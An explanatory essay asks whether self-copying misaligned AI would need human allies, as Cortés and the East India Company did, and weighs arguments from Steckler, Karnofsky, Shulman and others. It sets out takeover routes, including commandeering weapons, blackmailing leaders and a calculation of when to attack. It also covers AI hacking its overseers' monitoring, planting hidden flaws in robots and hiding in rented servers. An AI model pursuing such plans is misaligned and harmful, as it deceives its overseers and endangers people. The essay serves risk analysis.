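# Would AI that can copy itself need human allies, as conquerors did?

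## Conquerors, their local allies and AI that can copy itself

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence compare a possible AI takeover with the European conquests of Mexico, Peru and India. In a takeover, AI systems would gain control over human societies against people's will. The systems are usually assumed to be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers and users did not intend and would reject. The conquerors look like a useful precedent because they began with small forces, far from home, and they or their successors came to rule millions of people. But they had a great deal of local help. Most of the soldiers who took the Aztec capital in 1521 were indigenous, and most of the soldiers who held India for Britain were Indian. These people could bargain, hold back or change sides because the conquerors needed them. An AI system can add to its numbers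 by copying itself, which the conquerors could not do, so it is unclear whether it would need human help, and for how long.

### The fall of Tenochtitlan

Hernán Cortés left Cuba in February 1519 with about 450 men and reached the Gulf coast of Mexico in April, where he allied with the Totonacs, who paid tribute to the Aztec empire. In August he marched inland, against the orders of the governor of Cuba, and in September he met the army of Tlaxcala, an independent state that was losing a long war with the Aztecs. He lost more than 45 Spaniards and used up nearly all his food in the fighting before the two sides made an alliance. Hassig (2016), in *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico*, thinks the alliance was the Tlaxcaltecs' idea, since they had seen that Spanish weapons could break open a battle line for their own much larger army to pour through. Cortés entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztecs' island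 capital, on 8 November. Six days later he seized the ruler, Moctezuma, and governed through him for about eight months. In the spring of 1520, while Cortés was on the coast defeating a Spanish expedition sent to arrest him, the men he had left in Tenochtitlan massacred unarmed Aztecs at a festival, and the city rebelled. Cortés returned, was trapped and fled on the night of 30 June, losing more than 860 Spaniards. Fewer than 500 escaped to Tlaxcala. Smallpox reached the Valley of Mexico in October and killed about 40 per cent of the people of central Mexico within a year. At the end of December Cortés and his allies returned to the valley. They spent the spring fighting or winning over the surrounding cities, and in late May 1521 they attacked the capital along its causeways, with thirteen small warships on the lake. The last Aztec ruler, Cuauhtemoc, surrendered on 13 August.

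By the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Spaniards were a tiny part of the besieging army. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the essay that did most to bring the conquest into discussions of AI, puts the forces at about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 indigenous warriors. Historians give similar figures. Hassig describes three land armies, each with about 200 Spaniards and 20,000 to 25,000 allies, and reckons that Spaniards made up no more than one per cent of the attackers. In *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the historian Matthew Restall also puts their share below one per cent. Bueno Bravo (2015), in *Los aliados de Cortés en la conquista de México*, gives 900 Spaniards among more than 150,000 allies. Her number comes from Cortés's own letters, and he had reason to give a high one, because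 he was explaining why he could not have stopped his allies from slaughtering the people of the city. Spanish veterans had every reason to play the allies down, because they wrote to advertise their own feats. These sources can't provide an exact count, but even the lowest of these estimates implies roughly eighty or more indigenous fighters for each Spaniard.

Hassig thinks indigenous leaders, not Cortés, probably commanded these fighters whenever large forces took the field. After the defenders captured 68 Spaniards at the end of June 1521 and executed them on top of the main temple, tens of thousands of the besiegers went home to their families and fields. Restall recounts that they returned in July, once hunger and disease had weakened the city and the defenders were retreating. The Tlaxcaltecs and the others were local allies, meaning groups in the conquered region that fight or work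 beside the conqueror for their own reasons. An ally defects when it withdraws its support or joins the other side, so the besiegers who left in June defected for a few weeks.

### The sepoys of the East India Company

In India, by contrast, the British East India Company relied mostly on sepoys, Indian soldiers under European command. London merchants founded the Company in 1600 to trade. It hired guards for its Indian settlements, then raised armies, and by the mid-1850s governed two thirds of the subcontinent. A University of Nottingham account of colonial India puts its forces at nearly 100,000 soldiers around 1800. The National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company* puts them at 250,000 in the early nineteenth century, more than many nations had. Cartwright, in *Sepoy*, counts about 45,000 British soldiers and more than 230,000 sepoys by the middle of the century, or about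 five sepoys to each British soldier.

Tlaxcala was an ally of the Spaniards with its own rulers, army and war aims, and it could make peace with the Aztecs if the Spaniards disappointed it. Sepoys were auxiliaries, a term for local people enlisted in the conqueror's own forces or administration. They served under British officers for a wage and the prospect of a pension. They could still refuse orders, and in 1857 a large part of the East India Company's Bengal army did.

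### What copying adds, and what it leaves out

When developers train an AI model, computers adjust a very large set of numbers until the model performs its tasks well, and the result is stored in a file. To run the model, somebody loads the file onto suitable chips and starts it. The same file can run on a thousand other machines at once. A copy is another running instance of the same AI model, and it needs only computing hardware and power to start work. It immediately has all the original's skills, such as writing software or drafting a contract in Portuguese.

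Cortés could not copy his soldiers. A new Spanish soldier took about twenty years to grow up and then had to cross an ocean. The largest single addition to his forces came from an expedition that the governor had sent to arrest him, whose men he won over partly with bribes. Copies of one AI model start out with the same training and so, presumably, with much the same goals. That makes them less likely to work against each other, but copies that work on different tasks with different information may still reach different conclusions about what to do.

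Each copy still needs chips and electricity to run. If the available chips are already busy, a new copy has to wait or slows the others down. The number of copies that could run at once therefore depends on how many chips exist and who controls them. At present, people make the chips, run the power stations and replace the parts that fail.

Copying software is faster than building robots. A skill learned by one robot can be sent as a file to every other robot of the same design, but each new robot needs its own motors, batteries, sensors and metal, and nearly as much factory time as the last. Without machines to operate, a million copies of a model can plan, write, program and persuade, but they cannot carry anything. Cortés relied heavily on porters in 1521. More than 8,000 indigenous porters carried the timbers for his warships from Tlaxcala across the mountains to the lake, and another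 2,000 brought the food, as Bueno Bravo relates. Whether an AI could do without such people depends on the supply of robots as well as copies, and the two may grow at different speeds.

### Leverage

Leverage is the power to get concessions because you can withhold something the other side needs or harm it in some other way. Suppose a bakery has only one baker who can work the ovens. If the baker asks for a raise just before a large order is due, the owner will probably agree, because the shop would otherwise have nothing to sell. If ten equally good bakers were waiting outside, ready to start that night at the old wage, the owner would need a baker just as much but would have no reason to grant the raise. The baker would regain some leverage if a rival shop were willing to pay for the recipes, because leaving would then hurt the owner even with a replacement available.

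Cortés had almost no alternative to Tlaxcala as an ally, and nobody else on the same scale to turn to in two episodes that Bueno Bravo describes. When he marched against the expedition from Cuba in 1520, he asked the Tlaxcaltecs for 4,000 warriors. They refused because, they said, their quarrel was with the Aztecs alone, and he went without them. A few weeks later he came back to Tlaxcala beaten and wounded. Its rulers considered making a deal with the Aztecs, perhaps handing over the Spaniards to seal a peace, before they decided to continue the alliance.

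A single sepoy, like the other baker, was easy to replace. Soldiering was a respected trade in India, and the Company could always find recruits by offering pay, pensions and land, according to the National Army Museum. But the Company depended on the sepoys as a body. Sir John Shore, governor-general in the 1790s, called its army the "bulwark of our power", and the Company could not have replaced most of it in a season, however many men wanted to join.

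An AI with spare chips can replace any copy of itself with another that is just as capable, so it has a ready supply of workers for any job a copy can do. For physical work, it is also limited by the supply of suitable robots. Beyond that limit, it would have to hire, trick or force people to do the work, much as earlier conquerors did.

### How the conquest entered the AI debate

Kokotajlo published the essay in February 2020 on the website of AI Impacts, a project that studies the long-run effects of AI, and traced its basic idea to an earlier online comment by a user named JoshuaFox. The essay responded to an argument then common among people who worked on AI risk. They argued that to take over the world, an entity must be stronger than the rest of the world combined, so it must either start out as something like the United States or China or grow far faster than everyone else for a while.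 They thought neither was likely for a single AI system, because progress in AI would probably be spread over many places.

Kokotajlo countered with three conquerors: Cortés in Mexico; Francisco Pizarro, who entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers; and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who by 1513 had taken ports that controlled much of the Indian Ocean's trade, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Each commanded only a tiny share of the world's resources. The conquerors had better weapons than their enemies, but not overwhelmingly better, and they knew little about the places they attacked and quarrelled among themselves. Kokotajlo concluded that somewhat better technology, diplomacy and strategy can together be enough, and that a takeover by a small AI is less implausible than many people thought. For the question of allies, diplomacy matters most. Kokotajlo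 pictured people with AI advisers fighting other people and the advisers ending up in charge, rather than a war between humans and robots.

Kokotajlo acknowledged in the essay that he was not a historian, that he had worked from encyclopedia articles, and that three cases prove nothing about AI. Readers objected that Old World diseases, not cunning, had destroyed the American empires. Kokotajlo at first conceded that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three books on the conquests. Disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. In Mexico it badly weakened the Aztecs before the siege, but it cannot explain why Tlaxcala joined Cortés, because the alliance was already a year old when smallpox reached the valley.

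The size of the armies poses a harder problem for the comparison. In October 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel still used the conquest as a precedent for AI takeover. In *Si Sheppard* (Patel 2026), an interview with the military historian of that name, Patel described conquistadors winning against odds of a hundred or even a thousand to one, with 99 per cent or more of their fighting forces drawn from the people they were going to subjugate. Both claims can be true of different battles, but they cannot both be true of the siege that decided the war. Kokotajlo gives the defenders of Tenochtitlan 80,000 to 300,000 warriors, about as many as the attackers had. Cortés's side was large because other people had joined it, and Bueno Bravo even says that the indigenous peoples saw the war as an Indian struggle for power. The case shows that a newcomer can be very weak alone and still win, provided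 that it finds allies.

Would a misaligned AI that can copy itself and run robots need human allies or auxiliaries, and if so, for how long? If it did need them, could people restrain it by withholding their help? As the bakery example shows, the answer to the second question could be no even if the AI needed people. It might need human labour in general but be able to replace any person or group who refused, or it might need people who did not know whom they were working for.

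Some expect that AI would need human allies because it would depend on human labour for its power, chips and repairs, and that people would therefore keep some leverage over it. Others expect copies and robots to do the work that allies once did, so that human leverage would be weak from the start or soon disappear. A third group emphasises human disunity. They expect rival states, companies or factions to bring AI in to gain an advantage over one another, which would give it allies whether or not it needed them.

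## The view that AI would need human allies

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Jake Steckler says he thinks AI is unlikely to take over by force. Steckler, a former company commander in US Army aviation, is a research scholar at GovAI, which studies AI policy. Some researchers do see early signs of such a takeover in the events of 2026, when AI agents escaped from their test environments and broke into companies' computers. Steckler's essay is about military force rather than alliances, but most of the obstacles it describes are people whose work or consent an AI would need.

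Steckler rejects a scenario from Ajeya Cotra, who investigated one of the year's hacking incidents. In her scenario, AI companies hand more and more of their work to AI agents, and a rogue group of agents gains control of a company and of the models it develops next. By then governments and militaries depend so heavily on these models that the agents can seize power by force. Steckler doubts the last step, from computers to weapons. An AI would have to want to take that step and be physically able to defeat or deter armies, and people would have to be careless enough to give it the means.

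### Three routes to military power

Steckler describes three ways an AI could get that power, which it could combine. One is to take over existing weapons. In the most common version, a military has built AI-enabled drones and left software in control of them, and the AI uses them against that military. Officials would first have to buy such weapons and give up control of them. With most of today's equipment, crews would also have to operate the weapons during the takeover.

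An AI could also build its own arsenal, but it would have to set up automated factories, capture existing ones or persuade enough people to do the manufacturing. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, a superintelligent AI kills humanity in 2030, once its factories have spread far enough. Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, objects on similar grounds in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*. Kaveh argues that it takes a long time to haul the material for a machine civilisation across the globe, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without being caught. This is a stronger objection to extinction by 2030 than to takeover, since an AI could gain control of a government without moving much material.

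The remaining route is to get militaries not to fight. An AI could threaten, blackmail or persuade leaders into ordering their forces to stand down, or gain control of something so dangerous, such as the American nuclear arsenal, that nobody would dare resist. It would need few workers for this, but officers and soldiers of every rank would have to obey the order to stand down. Cortés ruled Tenochtitlan through the captive Moctezuma in much this way, but only until the city rebelled the following spring.

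An officer who obeys an order to stand down is not an ally as Tlaxcala was, because the officer shares no war aims with the AI and may not know that it is behind the order. But the plan would fail if enough officers refused, and Steckler's argument depends on how many people could refuse.

### Weapons that need crews

The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. It operates thousands of combat aircraft, thousands of tanks and artillery pieces, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. Steckler writes that this equipment is "generally physically secured, operated by people, and detached from the internet". He was one of hundreds of company commanders, and was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and guns. He thinks that AI agents in full control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled virtually none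 of it. He may well be right about the equipment, but an army would struggle to keep moving fuel, spare parts and orders in a country without electricity, so an AI might weaken it a good deal without disabling its equipment directly.

Most drones in service have human pilots, even though drones look like the easiest weapons for an AI to take over. The AI on board is usually narrow software for a task such as recognising a vehicle, not the kind of general-purpose model that might plan a takeover. Somebody has to switch on a small drone by hand before it can fly, and crews load larger attack drones onto catapults to launch them.

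*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that Russia and Ukraine each make millions of unmanned vehicles a year, all of which still need at least one pilot and often a crew. A growing number of the aerial drones trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, because the enemy can't jam a cable. It would presumably also be hard for an AI to break into one. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only drones and unmanned ground vehicles, but people steered the ground vehicles remotely, and infantry then advanced behind them.

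An AI that wanted to seize the American arsenal would therefore have to wait for the military to replace much of it, and Steckler expects that to take a long time. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. The Army took twelve years to introduce a new fitness test. In 2023 the Pentagon started a programme called Replicator to supply several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most of them were a model that costs about $100,000, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000.

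### Do the obstacles multiply?

Steckler accepts that a superintelligent AI might overcome any one of these obstacles, but he argues that the scenario is improbable because of the "compounding unlikelihood" of overcoming them all. For example, if there were five obstacles and an AI had an independent 50 per cent chance of overcoming each, its chance of overcoming all five would be about 3 per cent.

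But the obstacles are probably not independent. The best evidence is in Steckler's own Carnegie paper, which concludes that a total war with an equal opponent such as China would lower most of the barriers to military AI at once. Funding would increase, reviews would get shorter and commanders would accept tools they had resisted. Ukraine's leaders, for example, were at first sceptical of small piloted drones but accepted them when the alternative was losing more territory.

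Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of such a war, and that the AI has a 90 per cent chance of getting past each obstacle if war comes and a 40 per cent chance if it doesn't. The average chance for each obstacle is still one half, but the chance of getting past all five is now about 13 per cent, four times as high as before. These numbers are invented, and a war would not make every obstacle easier to get past. American drone makers rely on Chinese components, so a war with China could speed up the Pentagon's decisions but slow drone production. The AI's own ability also affects several obstacles at once, since a system clever enough to deceive a general is probably good at designing drones and breaking into networks too.

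The three routes are at least partly alternatives, so an AI would not have to overcome every obstacle on the list. An AI that persuaded a government to stand down, for example, would not need to launch any drones. If each route had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 27 per cent, though it would be lower if the same things blocked all three. An AI could also choose the route where the fewest people could stop it. The Nation (2026) lists the integration of AI into nuclear weapons control among the military uses that deserve attention, and control of nuclear weapons could make millions of crewed weapons irrelevant.

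So the multiplication cannot yield a reliable probability. Steckler's physical evidence is stronger, and shows that an AI fighting a large army with the weapons of 2026 would need thousands of people to crew, launch and supply them.

### How far militaries have brought AI in

Omar Khursheed's *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, defends the view that Steckler rejects. Khursheed argues that militaries are already giving AI the kind of control it would need to take over.

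There is a good deal of evidence that militaries are adopting AI quickly, at least for office and targeting work. The US military's Maven system, built by Palantir, picks out possible targets from images and other data. An official quoted in Steckler's paper said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. After Maven's operators got access to Claude, a general-purpose model made by Anthropic, the number rose to 5,000. NATO declared its own version of Maven fully operational in August 2026, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). War on the Rocks reports that in May the Pentagon raised the number of companies that may supply the most advanced AI models to its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching expansion of its staff or facilities for evaluating the models. Senator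 Elissa Slotkin told defence officials that all the armed services use Anthropic's models, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagons 55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

These systems advise people, who still make the decisions but may have little time for each one. At 5,000 targets a day, the military would process one about every 17 seconds. Many officers share the work, so each has longer than that, but critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that targeting may outrun people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer who approves whatever the system recommends would do little to stop a misaligned AI.

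American forces hit about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day, far below the 5,000 a day that their AI targeting software could handle. AI multiplied the number of targets on the list, but each strike still required aircraft or missiles, crews and bombs. Even office work has changed less than one would expect from the AI contracts. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, sees little sign of a revolution in office work at the Pentagon.

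Some weapons already act alone once a person has started them. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships. When too many missiles are coming in for the crew to handle, an operator can switch on an algorithm that finds and shoots them without further orders. Some missiles that home in on radar work similarly. A pilot fires one at a suspected radar, and after a certain distance the missile searches for the radar and destroys it without supervision. Such weapons still need people, but fewer of them, and those people have to decide earlier because a pilot can't stop the missile after firing it.

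Jamming gives armies a strong reason to go further in this direction. A drone that finds its own way and chooses its own target keeps working when the enemy cuts the radio link to the pilot. In Ukraine, AI guidance modules cost about $300. Steckler cites one estimate that they help raise the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The rules may loosen as well. President Trump has ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Democrats in Congress fear a loss of human control over lethal decisions. A 2024 article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, argued that moral objections should not hold back military AI with the power to make such decisions. TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons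 by 2030* (2026) quotes a former head of the CIA who expects AI to start coordinating groups of autonomous weapons within four years.

Armed forces have adopted AI for planning and targeting much faster than you would expect from Steckler's stories of horses and floppy disks, but people still load, launch and repair nearly all the weapons. Khursheed's argument is therefore stronger as a forecast than as a description of 2026. The two sides disagree mainly about how long armed forces will need people for this work.

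### Why an AI might attack while it still needed people

For a single AI with no competitors, it might be safest to wait until it could do without human help. But several AI systems, or groups of them, might each hope to end up in control. Whichever group seized the world's large data centres first would gain a great advantage, because copies need computers to run on. It would also start a war with humanity, possibly before it was strong enough to win. A group that waited would grow stronger, but a rival might seize the data centres first.

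Suppose a group of AIs has a 40 per cent chance of winning if it attacks now and a 90 per cent chance if it waits two years. Without rivals, it should wait. Now add a 60 per cent chance that a rival attacks within those two years and leaves the group no chance of winning. Waiting then gives the group only a 36 per cent chance (40 per cent of 90 per cent), so attacking now is slightly better. In general, if *p* is the chance of winning now, *r* the chance of winning later if no rival attacks first, and *q* the chance that a rival does, the group does better to attack now when *p* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *r*.

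Human allies matter here because they raise *p*, the group's chance of winning if it attacks now. With the figures above, the group would attack early only if it put the chance of a rival's attack above about 56 per cent. If human allies raised *p* from 40 to 60 per cent, that threshold would fall to about one in three. An AI in a race might therefore look for human allies even if it expected to have no use for them a few years later. People who offered their help could make the war start sooner.

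Cortés was in a race of this kind with other Spaniards. He marched inland against the governor's orders instead of waiting for a larger, safer expedition under someone else's command. With slightly different luck, the Aztecs could have destroyed his army in 1520. But they would still have faced other Europeans later, and their long-term prospects against a determined Spain were poor. Similarly, people might defeat the first AI to attack them because it attacked too soon, and then face a stronger one.

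An AI might also choose not to attack at all. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argues that the classic case for AI risk depends heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. An AI that couldn't would have to weigh its chance of winning against what it would lose by failing. If it depended on people who might desert it, it would have more reason to settle for something less than control. But an AI that is unsure of winning also has a motive for cruelty that one able to win easily would lack. It might threaten people to get their cooperation, as Cortés used terror to frighten towns into joining him or giving up.

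### Promises and reputation

The same uncertainty could lead an AI to treat its allies well, because an AI that expects to need more allies has a selfish reason to reward the ones it has. Suppose it promises the staff of a region's power stations that they will keep their jobs and their safety if they keep the electricity on. Once it controls the region, it might gain a little by breaking the promise, but staff at other power stations would hear of it and be less likely to cooperate. Proponents of this argument cite the lasting benefits that Spain gave its indigenous allies, though whether conquerors generally kept their word is a question for historians.

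Copying might strengthen the effect. If one copy of a model betrays its allies, people will have reason to distrust all the others, whereas the Tlaxcaltecs could blame one Spanish captain and still deal with the next. Rival AI systems might be watching too, and an AI that hoped to make agreements with them would want them to believe its promises.

The protection lasts only while the AI benefits from a reputation for honesty, which it no longer does once it has no useful allies left to recruit and no rivals. The people in most danger are those whose help it needs only once. They would do better to ask for their reward in advance, or in a form the AI can't take back. A reputation for revenge can also be useful to an AI, so the same reasoning that leads it to reward its allies could lead it to punish people who refuse to help, to deter others from refusing.

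### Time, warning and refusal

Those who hold this view infer that if AI needs people, people will have some warning, time to respond and a chance to refuse. Removing the physical bottlenecks would take years, and Steckler expects the world to become more alert to AI risks in the meantime. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes how such a period might look. An AI that had gained control of one country would rule through human front men and keep its role secret, because nobody would welcome a takeover. It would then build robots to run the country's machinery, and would be most exposed to outside attack while doing so.

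Time helps only people who notice the danger and can act on it. The Aztecs had almost eleven months between driving Cortés out and his attack on the capital, but smallpox and the loss of the surrounding cities left them weaker by the end. An AI could use a delay to gain computers, robots and supporters while governments argued about what it intended. Human refusal also has limits, because a drone crew can refuse a strange order only if they recognize that it is strange, and an AI that can easily find another crew loses little when one refuses.

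The US government is trying to shorten the delays that Steckler counts on. A presidential memorandum signed in June 2026 calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of military AI. Steckler's Carnegie paper also favours faster adoption, because he worries that the United States would enter a major war unprepared. But he wants to keep testing and oversight, and to leave people with real authority over the use of force. Under his proposals, the Pentagon would buy drones faster, but an officer could still refuse to launch them.

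## The view that copies and robots would replace allies

The crews and officers in Steckler's account can stop an AI by refusing to help only if nothing else can do their work. Some writers on AI risk expect copies and robots to do it before long. Their argument has six steps:

1. Conquerors such as Cortés were few and could not quickly add to their numbers, so they needed local people.
2. This need gave local people leverage.
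3. An AI can run more copies of itself on any chips it controls, so it would not run short of planners, programmers, negotiators or clerks.
4. Robots and automated weapons can do physical work, so it would not run short of fighters, porters or mechanics either.
5. An AI with enough of both would not need human allies, and people would gain nothing by withholding their help.
6. The history of conquest therefore understates the danger. The conquerors won even though they had to keep their allies content, and an AI would not have to.

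The argument depends most on its claim about robots. Tlaxcala and the sepoys support its claim about conquerors, and AI companies already run many copies of their models. But copies alone cannot do physical work, and as of 2026 people still crew and supply nearly all weapons. The conclusion about history also depends on robots, because Tlaxcala not only restrained Cortés but supplied much of his army. An AI with neither allies nor robots would have no allies to restrain it, but it would be too weak to take advantage of that.

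### How many copies could run

A well-known estimate of the number of copies comes from *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky argued that AI could defeat people without being cleverer than them, because it could outnumber them.

Training a model takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky based his figures for both on a report by Cotra, which estimated how much computing an AI would need to do a human's intellectual work. He assumed that training takes 10³⁰ operations (the additions and multiplications that chips carry out) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could also run about 300 million copies for a year.

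That is more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treated it as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each chip, so there might soon be billions of them. The company would also still have the computers it trained the model on. If the training had taken a hundred days, those computers could run more than a billion copies at once.

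The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Karnofsky supposed that a single model, built around 2036, could do anything a person can do from a computer at home. He also chose a running cost one-tenth of Cotra's central estimate. With her central estimate for that cost and the same training run, the number of copies falls to about 30 million. Karnofsky notes that using all of her central estimates would give more copies than his figures do, but of a model that arrives later.

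By the end of 2026, it is possible to estimate the number of AI agents from the chip supply instead. Li and Bye (2026) did this in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits chip production, to estimate how many AI chips the industry could make from 2025 to 2027. They then multiplied that number by how many agents each chip can run at once, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. For today's most capable models, this gives 33 to 171 million agents, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Because an agent can work all 168 hours of the week, these would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese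 model.

Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than computing power, which grew 2.6 times. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

These figures describe what the hardware could do, and nobody has counted the agents actually at work. Companies also need chips to train models and run experiments, and new data centres may open late. Li and Bye use 20 per cent as a cautious guess at the share of computing that serves paying customers, which would be enough to run about 7 to 34 million agents. Several companies' models would share that total, so there would be fewer copies of any one model. Epoch AI's older *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated 7 million for a company of that kind, with a range from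 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch added that AI could not yet fully replace that many employees. Still, a million copies would be four times the size of the East India Company's army in the early nineteenth century, though those soldiers could fight physically, which software alone cannot do.

### An army that stops obeying

An AI might not need to build or capture robots, because people may build them for it. The researcher Carl Shulman described such a scenario in a 2023 interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. In it, AI systems hack the computers they run on, which their developers also use to monitor and correct them, so the developers then see only good news. Meanwhile governments build factories and robots with AI's help and, because they distrust one another, automate their armies as well. Shulman thinks a country a year or two ahead of its rivals could hold off on automating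 its army, but might take the risk once they began to catch up. AI systems design the new equipment and leave hidden weaknesses in it. Eventually a government's automated army disobeys an order, and by then the machines are far stronger than anything people control directly, so nobody can force them to obey.

Cortés relied on Tlaxcalan soldiers to defeat the Aztecs. On this view, an AI would not need such allies because it could use copies of itself and robots instead, and the people it defeated would already have built the computers, robots and power plants it needed.

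Shulman makes two strong assumptions. He assumes that every AI system has joined the plot, so none warns people about the others. He also assumes that robots and factories multiply fast enough to produce such an army within months. That timescale looks very optimistic for the industry of 2026, since the Pentagon's Replicator programme delivered only hundreds of drones in two years, but the programme is weak evidence about factories in which robots build robots. A slower build-up would give people more time to discover the plot, but it would not save them if they didn't discover it.

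The AI also has to be willing to wait until the robots exist. Shulman says it might not be, because a newer model could replace it or somebody could uncover the plan. An AI that acted earlier would need people. It could hire them with stolen money, or offer technology to a government that had fallen behind in exchange for workers and buildings. But Shulman concedes that tens of billions of stolen dollars would not pay for a national army.

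### Fewer allies, each worth more

Shulman cites the fall of Tenochtitlan and finds it plausible that human factions pursuing their own interests would carry out much of humanity's subjugation. But he told Patel that an AI able to strengthen its allies "needs less of them". His example is the American invasions of Iraq, where he puts the ratio of losses at about 100 to 1 in America's favor, largely because American weapons hit their targets. Better software could improve the aim of existing missiles and vehicles before any factory built new ones. It might also find hidden submarines and mobile nuclear launchers, so a small group of allies could soon become too dangerous to attack.

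Suppose an AI needs the fighting strength of 100,000 ordinary soldiers. If its help makes each allied soldier as effective as ten ordinary ones, it needs only 10,000, and many more states could supply that number. Cortés had no substitute for Tlaxcala, but an AI that needed a tenth as many soldiers could play several small states off against one another, so each would have less leverage.

Strengthening an ally could be dangerous, because 10,000 soldiers who fight like 100,000 would be a formidable enemy if they changed sides. But much of their extra strength would come from software that the AI could switch off. Tlaxcala would have kept its army if it had left Cortés, whereas a state that relied on an AI to aim its missiles would be much weaker if it broke with the AI.

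Patel objected that the Taliban and the Vietcong had beaten the United States with old weapons. Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position in those wars, but that legal, ethical and reputational limits made it hard for them to suppress an insurgency. An AI might not observe such limits, and it could watch and listen through billions of smartphones. This surveillance would replace many of the local clerks, police and informers conquerors relied on to control a population. The AI would still need a robot or a person to stop any plot it overheard.

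### Orders that people can refuse

Human rulers depend on other people too, and AI could end that dependence in much the same way. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, points out that even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. An order to fire on a crowd passes through many people, and it fails if enough of them refuse. Machines that obeyed one person would remove that check. Forethought thinks that the people most likely to attempt such a coup are leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that they could succeed even in an established democracy.

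*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extends the argument from soldiers to whole populations. Governments have reason to pay for schools and roads because productive citizens bring in more tax, and citizens can make demands because their leaders need them for both the economy and the army. If AI did the work, governments would have much less reason to invest in their citizens. Drago and Laine compare this with countries that live on oil or minerals, whose rulers can often neglect their people without much harm to themselves.

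The comparison has exceptions. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar incomes per person from natural resources, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s onwards. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births to 9, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Research that Drago and Laine cite attributes the generosity of states such as Oman to credible threats of revolt. So people whose labour a ruler does not need may still have leverage if they can threaten his rule. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap, effective drones.

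Automating an army could also make a coup harder. Programmers can write limits on the army's use into its software, and these might restrain a general more than custom restrains officers today. A coup would need fewer people to go along with it, but the machines might refuse to take part, so Drago and Laine consider the overall effect uncertain. The software limits would protect less against a misaligned AI that had broken into the computers enforcing them, as in Shulman's scenario.

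A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *AI-enabled coups*, thought that a human coup would make an AI takeover much easier. Anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. A ruler who gets rid of soldiers because they might refuse orders has nobody to send against the machines if the machines disobey.

### Shared flaws and vulnerable hardware

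The main objection to the replacement argument is that copies of a model share its flaws, which may make a large group of them weaker than it looks. A message that tricks one copy into revealing its plans will probably trick the others, whereas a bribe that won over one Spanish captain might have offended the next. Patel cited Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, who showed how a programmer could hide a login for himself in the copies of a system. Patel used this to illustrate how AI might gain secret control of robots, but people could use the same method against AI by planting a weakness in a model before anyone copied it.

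An AI that noticed the flaw in time could repair it in every copy. It could also run many different versions of itself, so that no single trick worked on all of them. But the more the versions differed, the less it could count on them to share the same goals, and shared goals are one of the main advantages of copies over allies. Versions that disagreed might have to bargain with one another, as Cortés did with Tlaxcala.

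Copies also need chips, and people can seize or destroy the buildings that house them. Shulman accepts that the number of giant data centres is limited and that people can identify them. Karnofsky agrees that the power to unplug the servers would make a takeover harder, but he expects a large population of AI systems to find somewhere safe first. They might pretend to work for a company while using its computers for their own ends. They might also persuade, deceive or threaten people into renting servers and buildings for them. These would officially be human property, so the authorities might not realise what was inside. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but notes that in revolutions people go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of success.

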